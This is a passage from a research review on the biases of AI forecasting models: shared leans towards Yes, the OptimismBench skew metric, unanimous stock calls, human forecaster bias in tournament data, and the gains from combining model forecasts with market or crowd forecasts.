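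The researchers then searched for the best pool of five forecasts, allowing several from the same model. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these effects and treat their sizes as indicative only. They also chose and scored the pool on the same 113 questions. Forecasts can also be similar because they are accurate, and the study does not report which way the models erred.

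*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models, without search, on about 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those resolved from the end of June 2025 onward. Among the Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The study attributes the rise to models hedging with similar, cautious forecasts when they have not memorized the outcome, which would be compression. But two models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which can itself make them correlate. The study also reports no signed errors, so it doesn't show whether the models lean in the same direction.

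Its calibration figures put the average squared gap between Claude Opus's forecasts and the observed frequencies at 0.012 on the later questions. The square of the directional bias cannot exceed this, so Opus's forecasts were at most about 11 percentage points too high or too low on average.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that when models had to answer Yes or No, some leaned towards Yes and others towards No. Its bias index is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on altered versions, and positive values indicate a lean towards Yes. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS scored −0.6, GPT-5.4 scored +0.2, and the most extreme of the six models scored +0.8.

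GPT-4o therefore leaned strongly towards No on these questions, although it had leaned towards Yes on Spiro's. Both results can be right, because a lean in forced Yes-or-No answers doesn't necessarily mean the same lean in probabilities. A model that gives 35% to events that happen 20% of the time overestimates them, but it will answer No every time if it has to choose between Yes and No.

### Good outcomes and Yes answers

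Leaning towards good outcomes is different from leaning towards Yes. An optimist gives too high a probability to "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" and too low a probability to "Will the ceasefire collapse before June?" A forecaster who leans towards Yes overestimates both. On questions that ask whether a war, crash or epidemic will happen, optimism would look like a lean towards No.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes) and of the bad one (the student does not pass). The scenarios are invented, so they have no real outcomes. The benchmark scores each pair of answers, in percentages, by its skew:

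skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Cho and Koshiyama treat a positive skew as optimism, and 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the skew disappeared.

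The formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which stays the same if the good and bad outcomes swap places, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that gives the student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing has a skew of zero, even if most such students fail. A model that gives 60% to both has a skew of +20. In an example from the paper, GPT-5.4 gave 72% to passing and 20% to failing, which counts as pessimistic because the skew is −8.

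A positive skew means the model's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite add up to more than 100%, which is close to a lean towards Yes. The next table uses Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown for six models, which comes from fewer runs. The last column is a simple indicator of whether a model favored good outcomes over bad ones.

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | P(good) − P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
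| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic on the benchmark, even though both gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. Cho and Koshiyama say that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating the probabilities of both good and bad outcomes rather than from optimism.

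The benchmark is more useful as a test for a lean towards Yes. Compression cannot cause a skew, because the two probabilities still add up to 100%. The average excess per answer is half the skew, or about 5 points for GPT-5.4, 2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 and −3 for Opus 4.6. These models do not all lean the same way, so a pool's skew depends on which models are in it. Averaging forecasts also averages their skews, so a pool of these three would have a skew of +3.0, less than a third of GPT-5.4's. But the scenarios contain little evidence, and Cho and Koshiyama did not test whether these leans persist when the models forecast real events.

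### When every model says Buy

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock. All three calls were Buys on 97.0% of these occasions in calm markets and 95.6% of those after a fall in the Nasdaq-100. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96.

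The high correlation is unsurprising, since three models that all output Buy are right or wrong together. A Buy also need not reflect a bias. Over roughly the next month, the stocks rose 53% of the time in calm markets and 62% of the time after a fall, so a calibrated forecaster who knew only those rates would say Buy every time. The 189 occasions also exclude any on which a model output Hold. Over the whole period, 27% of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, so the headline figures overstate how much the models agreed.

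Zhang also proves that if the common lean towards Buy is strong enough, unanimous agreement is no more informative than the base rate. In the proof, model j outputs Buy when z + b + eⱼ is positive, where z is a signal the models share, b is their common lean, and eⱼ is model j's own noise. As b grows, the probability d that at least one model outputs Sell falls to zero.

Let u be the base rate, the share of all cases in which the stock rises. The probability that the stock rises and all three models say Buy is at most u and at least u − d. Dividing by 1 − d, the probability of a unanimous Buy, gives the chance of a rise when all three say Buy:

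(u − d)/(1 − d) ≤ P(rise | unanimous Buy) ≤ u/(1 − d)

Both limits approach u as d approaches zero. The result holds however the models' noise is correlated. It does not measure how strongly these three models lean, as Zhang acknowledges, but the limits are already close together when 97% of calls are unanimous Buys. With u = 0.61 and d = 0.03, they are 59.8% and 62.9%.

In Zhang's data, agreement among the three models was barely informative. Unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall. Zhang puts these figures at 8.6 and 7.0 points above the base rate, but that base rate covers all stocks on all days, including those on which some model made no call. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which all three models made a call and the result was known. In Zhang's breakdown, the stock rose in 61 of 100 such cases in calm markets and in 42 of 61 (68.9%)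 after a fall, so unanimity added less than one point in calm markets and almost nothing after a fall.

An argument similar to the proof applies to probability forecasts. If several models lean so strongly towards Yes that they would give almost any event a probability above 50%, their agreement that a particular event is more than 50% likely is little evidence that it will happen.

### What could cause a common lean?

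Shared news cannot explain the leans in Spiro's study, because the models could not search. It is a more plausible reason for models to make the same errors on particular questions. The experiment with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini tested this directly by giving them partly different documents. This improved accuracy on one of two question sets, but a lean towards Yes remained.

Question wording may also bias models in the same direction. Forecasting questions usually ask whether something will happen, and people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models do the same, but they did not test this by reversing their questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 logic questions, such as whether someone who will probably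 be at a party might be there. Most models had a fixed preference for Yes or No, but they differed in which they preferred. Changing how a question expressed a negation changed accuracy by as much as 64 points. Hasan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Braun in which models leaned towards No in English. Wording therefore affects models' answers, but it does not push every model towards Yes.

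Models might share the same exaggerated expectations because their training data overlaps. Spiro proposes this explanation, along with similar post-training and similar architecture, but tests none of the three. On a subset of the questions, the three models' average lean ranged from +0.07 for geopolitics to +0.25 for technology. That would be consistent with training text that oversells new technology, but the technology figure comes from only 24 questions. Kim and colleagues link agreement between models to company and architecture, but this doesn't isolate the effect of training data either, since models from one company usually have much else in common.

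Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is the only one of these causes that researchers have isolated in a controlled comparison of models' leans. Cho and Koshiyama measured the skew of eleven open-weight models before and after post-training.

| Model family | Pairs compared | Change in skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
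| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Post-training can evidently change a model's lean a lot in either direction. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, and Llama-3.1-70B from −3.1 to +12.2. The models leaned differently before post-training, so training on broadly similar text had not given them a common lean. However, some of the models often failed to answer in the required format before post-training, so only about 60% of the answers were usable for two of the Llama models, and 11% for Mistral.

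The comparison does not show which part of post-training is responsible. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which may encourage overconfidence, while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. They have not tested this explanation.

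## Do human forecasters lean the same way as the models?

Most forecasters in the Good Judgment Project overestimated the probability of change. On questions that ask whether something will happen, this means they leaned towards Yes, as did the three models in Spiro's study. Superforecasters showed little or no such bias. When superforecasters and experts forecast AI progress in 2022, both groups underestimated it.

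### Bias, information and noise in the tournament data

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three influences on a forecaster's accuracy. It illustrates them with a forecast of whether two flips of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. Someone who learns the first flip's result should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise, because it has nothing to do with the outcome. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias.

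For real events, their BIN model adds up all the signals that bear on an event into a normally distributed variable Z with variance 1. The event happens if Z is above zero, and the mean of Z is set by the base rate. Each forecaster has an imperfect version of Z, called X here. Then:

bias = mean of X − mean of Z

information = Cov(X, Z)

noise = Var(X) − Cov(X, Z)

The forecast is Φ(X/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a point on the standard normal curve into the area under the curve to its left. The input to Φ is on the probit scale, which resembles log odds and also puts 50% at zero. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about either, they would correct for it, and an analyst could not detect it in the forecasts.

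Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to binary questions that were open for at most 180 days, using forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. They reversed questions where necessary so that Yes always meant a change from the status quo. Change happened on about 19% of the questions.

| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Implied average forecast of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | +0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 38% |
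| Trained individuals | +0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 37% |
| Trained teams | +0.31 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 32% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 21% |

The last column follows from the estimates because the model's average forecast is Φ((m + bias)/√(1 + noise)), where m is the mean of Z. The superforecasters' row comes from a smaller set of 140 questions with a base rate of 20%.

Untrained individuals put the chance of change at about twice its actual frequency. Their Brier score was 0.21, which is worse than the score of about 0.15 they would have got by always saying 19%. Noise accounts for part of their lean, because it pulls average probabilities towards 50%. With the same noise and no bias, their average forecast would have been 26%. For superforecasters, the 95% credible interval for bias runs from −0.29 to +0.13, so the data don't show a lean in either direction.

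The Good Judgment Project tried three ways of improving forecasts: training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and selecting the top 2% each year as superforecasters. How much bias, information or noise contributes to each improvement depends on the order in which an analyst changes them, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over all six orders. The middle columns of the next table give the resulting reductions as percentages of the comparison group's Brier score.

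| Change | From less bias | From more information | From less noise | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 0.14 → 0.08 |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement, although the training was meant to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. The superforecasters were chosen for their past accuracy, so the last row compares different people as well as different working conditions. The modeled reductions are smaller than the actual ones, especially in the last two rows, so the model explains only part of the improvement.

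"Noise" here means any variation unrelated to the outcome, including mistakes that most forecasters make together on a particular question. The model allows forecasters' errors to be correlated, but it does not separate shared noise from individual noise, so a large noise estimate doesn't mean that averaging would remove most of the error.

### Is the human lean compression?

With a base rate of 19%, compression towards 50% looks like a lean towards change. Forecasters who moved every probability about 60% of the way to 50% would also average 38%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that individual forecasts in these data were too close to 50%, and that moving the pooled forecast away from 50% reduced the measured bias, particularly for distant events. Averaging on the probit scale reduced noise but not bias, as expected from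 the arithmetic of pooling.

A shift towards Yes fitted the models' forecasts in Spiro's study better than compression alone did. People and models may therefore lean in the same direction for different reasons. If so, they would lean in opposite directions on questions where most events happened.

Human forecasters' bias also varied with the time left before a question resolved. Lower bias explained more of teams' advantage over individuals 60 days before resolution than close to it, and the same was true of superforecasters' advantage over ordinary teams. About ten days before resolution, the superforecasters' average forecast fell below the base rate, and they became more biased than the teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters were competing for rank. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly on most questions but risks a large loss on a few.

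Part of that fall may instead come from counting back from the date of resolution. If a question closes as soon as the change happens, the questions that reach their deadlines all resolve No, and a calibrated forecaster should give them a probability near zero by the end. Suppose each question lasts up to 100 days and has a 20% chance of change, spread evenly, and no news arrives. Five days before resolution, a calibrated forecaster's average forecast would be about 3%, which would look strongly biased against change because 20% of the questions end in change. At 30 days the effect is weaker, but it could hide some of the ordinary forecasters' lean towards change, and perhaps a small lean among superforecasters.

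### A panel that underestimated AI progress

Skilled forecasters can share a large error. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organizers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

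| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups gave all four outcomes less than an even chance, so pooling the groups could not have corrected the error.

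How surprising this was depends on how closely the outcomes were related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. If one development drove all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest probability in each column, which is about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The second case is closer to the truth, because all four outcomes depended on progress in language models and two of them were in mathematics. The panel therefore made one big mistake about the pace of AI, which is weak evidence about how it leans in general.

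The same people overestimated progress on climate technology, though they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

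Missing one piece of news explains some of the superforecasters' error on AI questions. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, notes that the model Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% in July 2022. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would exceed 55% by 2024. The record reached 69.6% by June 2023. The experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, possibly because they had learned of Minerva before forecasting.

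Not all human crowds underestimated AI in 2022. Steinhardt compared the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecasts, made after Minerva, with the June 2023 results and found them slightly more accurate than Steinhardt's own. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. This evidence covers only two questions, with a shorter horizon than the tournament's.

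### The Metaculus crowd and three models

Spiro compared the human and model leans directly on a subset of the Metaculus questions. The table gives the average signed error in each category, with the number of questions in parentheses. The crowd's error is shown separately for questions that resolved before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT launched.

| Category | Three models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
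|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +0.25 | +0.25 (16) | −0.08 (8) |
| Society | +0.17 | +0.13 (31) | +0.03 (15) |
| Health | +0.12 | −0.02 (34) | +0.17 (6) |
| Economics | +0.08 | 0.00 (20) | +0.02 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +0.07 | +0.07 (90) | −0.07 (19) |

Weighted by the number of questions in each category, the crowd's lean towards Yes was about +0.07 before ChatGPT and about zero afterwards. The models' lean over both periods was about +0.12. The crowd's earlier lean is roughly three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the later figure could easily be off by 0.04 or more. On these questions, the crowd used to lean towards Yes less strongly than the models, and it may have stopped. The crowd had an advantage in this comparison because it could follow the news, while the models could not search for it.

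In Study 3, Spiro tested whether the crowd and the models leaned most in the same categories. The correlation between their category averages was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Both estimates are very uncertain because there are only five categories, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.99 and from −0.93 to 0.80. Spiro's own test found no significant change between the periods (p = 0.92). Much of the apparent reversal comes from the technology category, which had 16 questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. Without it, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.41.

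Chance also inflates this correlation, as it did the one between the models' errors, because the models' and the crowd's average errors depend on the same outcomes. With 16 questions, chance can easily move the share of Yes outcomes by 11 percentage points, which moves both average errors by the same amount. About three quarters of the questions resolved in the earlier period, and the models' averages appear to cover both periods. The models' averages therefore share more outcomes with the crowd's earlier averages than with its later ones, which would make the earlier correlation higher even if no biases had changed.

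### How people and models could come to share a lean

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may absorb people's exaggerated expectations. Spiro favors this explanation because the crowd and the models already resembled each other before people could consult ChatGPT. The timing rules out ChatGPT as the cause of that earlier resemblance, but it doesn't show that training text was the cause, given the shared luck and the small number of categories. Cho and Koshiyama's finding that post-training can reverse a model's lean also suggests that the finished model may not keep any lean it inherited.

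Models can also pick up a lean from people's current forecasts. A bot that reads a market price or a crowd forecast may copy the crowd's error on that question, and developers can create the same dependence by tuning a bot to agree with the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, describes a prompt that Metaculus optimized to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the community prediction. In live forecasting on about 350 questions in autumn 2025, the optimized prompt scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. The synthesis lists outdated crowd forecasts as one possible reason for the lower score.

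Influence can run the other way when people consult models, as human forecasters now do, including Metaculus's Pros. Spiro's Study 2 looked for early signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. It compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 and fitted this equation:

change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

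The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts on average (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), but most of that movement disappears after controlling for the crowd's movement towards the truth. The remaining pull, 0.023, is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). At that size, a model forecast 20 percentage points above the crowd's would raise the crowd's forecast by about half a point. The confidence interval extends to a rise of 1.5 points, so a strong pull is unlikely.

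The study could have missed a weak pull, since it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough for an 80% chance, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300. The timing is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT was two months old in February 2023, and the model forecasts in the equation were made in 2025, so the crowd could not have read them. The result provides little evidence about forecasters who use today's models every day.

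### An experiment with biased assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how consulting a model affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, the 991 participants, who were recruited online, forecast six quantities for the following month, including a stock index, migrant arrivals and an exchange rate. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo and instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that did not give forecasts.

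The researchers call the second assistant "noisy", but its forecasts were also biased. When they asked it for direct answers, its forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. The superforecasting assistant's forecasts were too low on five of the six, by 4% to 55%.

The next table gives the errors in multiples of the control group's standard deviation. Its last two rows leave out a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many participants seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price.

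| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants reduced individual errors on the six questions, by 24% and 28%. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant still helped individuals but nearly doubled the crowd's error. One would expect this if the assistant reduced wild guesses, which have little effect on a median, and moved many people's forecasts upwards. The superforecasting assistant improved both individual and crowd forecasts.

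With all six questions included, however, the crowd using the biased assistant was the most accurate, and the researchers decided to analyze the results without the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. They concluded that the effect on crowds was unclear. Their description also doesn't specify whether the crowd figures are the errors of the median forecast or the medians of individual errors, but only the error of the median forecast would measure a pool's accuracy.

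## Does combining models with human forecasts cancel the bias?

Adding models to a human forecast usually makes it more accurate but does not reliably remove bias. Most studies of hybrid pools compare only Brier scores, which can improve while a bias towards Yes stays the same or grows. In a study of news headlines that did measure bias, simple averaging left the hybrid's bias about midway between those of its human and model members.

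### When a model's disagreement helps

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start from a forecast that already exists, such as a market price or a crowd median, and work out how much weight a model deserves beside it. Call the existing forecast g, the model's forecast f and the outcome y. The existing forecast has the error e = g − y, and the model disagrees with it by d = f − g. Giving the model a weight of λ produces the pool g + λd, whose error is e + λd. Its expected Brier score is:

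E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The first term is the Brier score of the existing forecast. Setting the derivative to zero, 2E[de] + 2λE[d²] = 0, gives the best weight and the resulting gain, meaning the reduction in the Brier score:

best λ = −E[de]/E[d²]

gain = E[de]²/E[d²]

The best weight on the model is positive when E[de] is negative, which happens if the model tends to be below the crowd where the crowd is too high and above it where the crowd is too low. If the model tends to differ from the crowd in the direction of the crowd's error, the best weight is negative. If the model's disagreement with the crowd is unrelated to the crowd's error, the best weight is zero, however large the disagreement is.

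The model doesn't need to be more accurate than the crowd. Its own error is e + d, so its Brier score exceeds the crowd's by D = 2E[de] + E[d²]. Substituting this into the formula for the best weight gives:

best λ = 1/2 − D/(2E[d²])

A less accurate model should therefore get a positive weight as long as D is smaller than the mean squared disagreement. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight is 1/2 and the gain is E[d²]/4. Averaging them therefore helps if they disagree at all, even if both lean towards Yes by the same amount.

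A bias shared by the model and human forecasts cancels out of their difference, d, so the pool keeps it, as does any pool whose weights sum to one. A mistake that both make about a particular question also cancels out, so the model can't correct that either.

If the biases differ, the best weight can make the pool more biased than the crowd. In the earlier example, humans had a bias of +0.04, models had a bias of +0.10, and the two groups' noise was uncorrelated. The formula gives the models a weight of 0.29, which cuts the squared error by 17%, from 0.0099 to 0.0082, but raises the bias from +0.04 to +0.058.

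### A test on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama, on 4,974 binary questions. The existing forecast was a market price on 2,941 questions, a crowd forecast on 1,513 and an average of statistical time-series models on 520. The models saw each question, its date and its resolution criteria, but not the existing forecast, and they could not search for news. The questions had already resolved when the models forecast them. Each model's training data ended at least 31 days before the date of the forecast, which makes leaked outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

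The method for combining the forecasts, which the researchers call a competence gate, goes through the questions in order of date and learns only from outcomes already known at each point:

1. It fits one set of weights for the existing forecast and the four models to all earlier questions, by least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The weights sum to one and can be negative.
2. It fits a second set to earlier questions from the same source, such as Polymarket, and averages the two sets. With n earlier questions from that source, the second set counts for n/(n + 50), which is half at 50 questions and 90% at 450.
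3. It computes the weighted sum, moves any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit, and recalibrates it with a curve fitted to earlier outcomes. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

The comparison forecast is the existing one after Platt scaling, so that the hybrid gets no credit for improvements that need no model.

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with existing forecast |
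|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.9% worse |
| Best pool of models only | 0.0873 | 15.3% worse |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | – |
| Hybrid, same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.9% better |
| Hybrid, weights by source, none negative | 0.0739 | 2.5% better |
| Hybrid, weights by source (competence gate) | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

The 95% confidence interval for the gate's improvement runs from 1.80% to 4.90%. Four methods more flexible than the gate improved slightly more, by 3.4% to 3.6%, but their differences from the gate were not statistically significant.

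A model that is 25% worse than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast when the two are combined. The best model's Brier score was about 0.019 higher than the crowd's, so giving the model some weight in an average can improve the score if the root mean square difference between the two forecasts is more than about 14 percentage points.

Using a separate weight for each question source helps more when the best weights differ more between sources. In theory, separate weights lower the Brier score by the sum of πₖAₖ(λₖ − λ)² over all sources, where πₖ is the share of questions from source k, Aₖ is its mean squared disagreement, λₖ is its best weight, and λ is the best single weight for all sources. In the test, they lowered the score by 0.0011 (interval 0.0003 to 0.0019).

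Negative weights also helped, and about a fifth of the fitted weights were negative. For example, if one model's forecasts are closer to 50% than everyone else's, giving that model a negative weight can undo the compression by moving the pooled forecast away from 50%.

None of this shows that the hybrid had less directional bias than the crowd. Tiwari and colleagues do not report signed errors, and a better Brier score does not imply a smaller directional bias. Removing a bias of 5 percentage points would improve the score by 0.0025, the size of the gate's gain, but so could correcting forecasts that were too high on some questions and too low on others. The second explanation is more likely because Platt scaling should already have removed most of any stable bias from the comparison forecast, probably leaving little for the models to correct. The final recalibration could also have removed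 some bias, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the gain.

### Where the models add most

The gain varied widely between sources. The table shows the market and crowd sources, including the crowd forecasting platform INFER and the prediction market Manifold.

| Source | Questions | Brier score of existing forecast | Gain from hybrid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFER | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
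| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |

Polymarket questions made up 38% of all questions but contributed only about 6% of the total gain. The largest gain, 0.0079, came on questions about US economic data, where the existing forecast came from time-series models rather than people.

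Within each market or crowd source, Tiwari and colleagues also ranked questions by how many people took part or how much they traded. The combined weight on the four models averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation, 0.15 and 0.08 in the next two quarters, and 0.03 in the busiest. A large crowd's forecast may already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts. But participants weren't assigned to questions at random, so busy questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

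The crowd can be biased even when a model's weight is near zero. Suppose a model repeats all of a market's errors and adds some random noise. The difference between their forecasts is then noise unrelated to the market's error, so the formula gives the model no weight. It would also give the model no weight if the market had no errors to correct. The weights do limit how much of the models' lean can enter the pool. If all four models leaned towards Yes by 10 points and the crowd did not lean, the pool would lean by 2 points on the quietest questions and 0.3 on the busiest, before recalibration.

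The models' stated confidence did not help identify when to give them more weight. Tiwari and colleagues used it to predict when a model would beat the existing forecast, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, whereas a prediction fitted to the models' performance relative to the existing forecast on earlier questions scored 0.68.

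The researchers set aside 1,173 later questions, starting on 26 February 2026, as a further check. The gain on these questions was 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main test, but the interval includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The researchers estimate that a conclusive test would need about 1,800 separate events, and this one had 947.

The gain may also be larger or smaller for today's best systems, which are stronger than these four models and can search for current news. That news could give a model information that a thin market lacks, but it could also make the model's errors more like the crowd's if both use the same articles.

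### Models that have seen the crowd's forecast

Showing a model the crowd's forecast makes the model more accurate but reduces the benefit of combining the two forecasts. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test with the crowd's forecast in the prompt, the models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the gain from combining fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' average distance from the crowd's forecast shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and their correlation with it rose from 0.60 to 0.84. This looks like copying, although the models could also have drawn legitimate conclusions from the crowd's forecast.

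Schoenegger and colleagues found something similar in the second study of their 2024 paper. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast the 31 tournament questions three times. After each forecast, the researchers gave the model the human crowd's median and asked it to revise. They told the model in the prompt that single forecasters find it hard to beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

| | First forecast | After seeing the crowd's median | Simple average of model and crowd |
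|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but averaging each model's original forecast with the human forecast was more accurate than using the revised forecast. The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant (p = 0.011 and p = 0.001), but the tests again treat repeated forecasts on the same 31 questions as independent.

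The comparison also leaves out the crowd's own score. The average beats the crowd alone only if half the mean squared disagreement between the model and the crowd exceeds the difference between the model's first score and the average's. For Claude 2, that difference is 0.08, so the model and the crowd would have to differ by more than about 40 percentage points (root mean square), compared with about 28 for GPT-4. The crowd alone was therefore probably more accurate than its average with Claude 2, and possibly than its average with GPT-4.

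Both models revised their forecasts more when they started further from the crowd's (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). Revising toward the crowd reduces a model's bias if the crowd is less biased. But the model also adopts some of any bias the crowd has, and averaging the two forecasts afterwards can't remove it.

### A search-equipped system and an earlier competition

The gate's gain on Polymarket was only 0.6%, which may be due more to the four models than to markets. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several LLM agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervisor agent runs further searches to settle their disagreements, and a statistical correction then moves the result away from 50%. On 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, compared with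 0.111 for the market price. A combination of the two scored 0.106, about 4.5% better than the price alone.

Search is a plausible reason for the larger gain, but it can also leak later information into retrospective tests. If a search returns an article written after the forecast date, the system has information the market price could not reflect, and the leak looks like useful disagreement. Alur and colleagues built a procedure to detect such leaks. They also tested the system live on open markets, where leaks are impossible, and found it competitive with market prices, though on a modest sample. As with the gate, the three Brier scores don't show whether the system and the market were biased in the same direction, or whether the combination was less biased than either.

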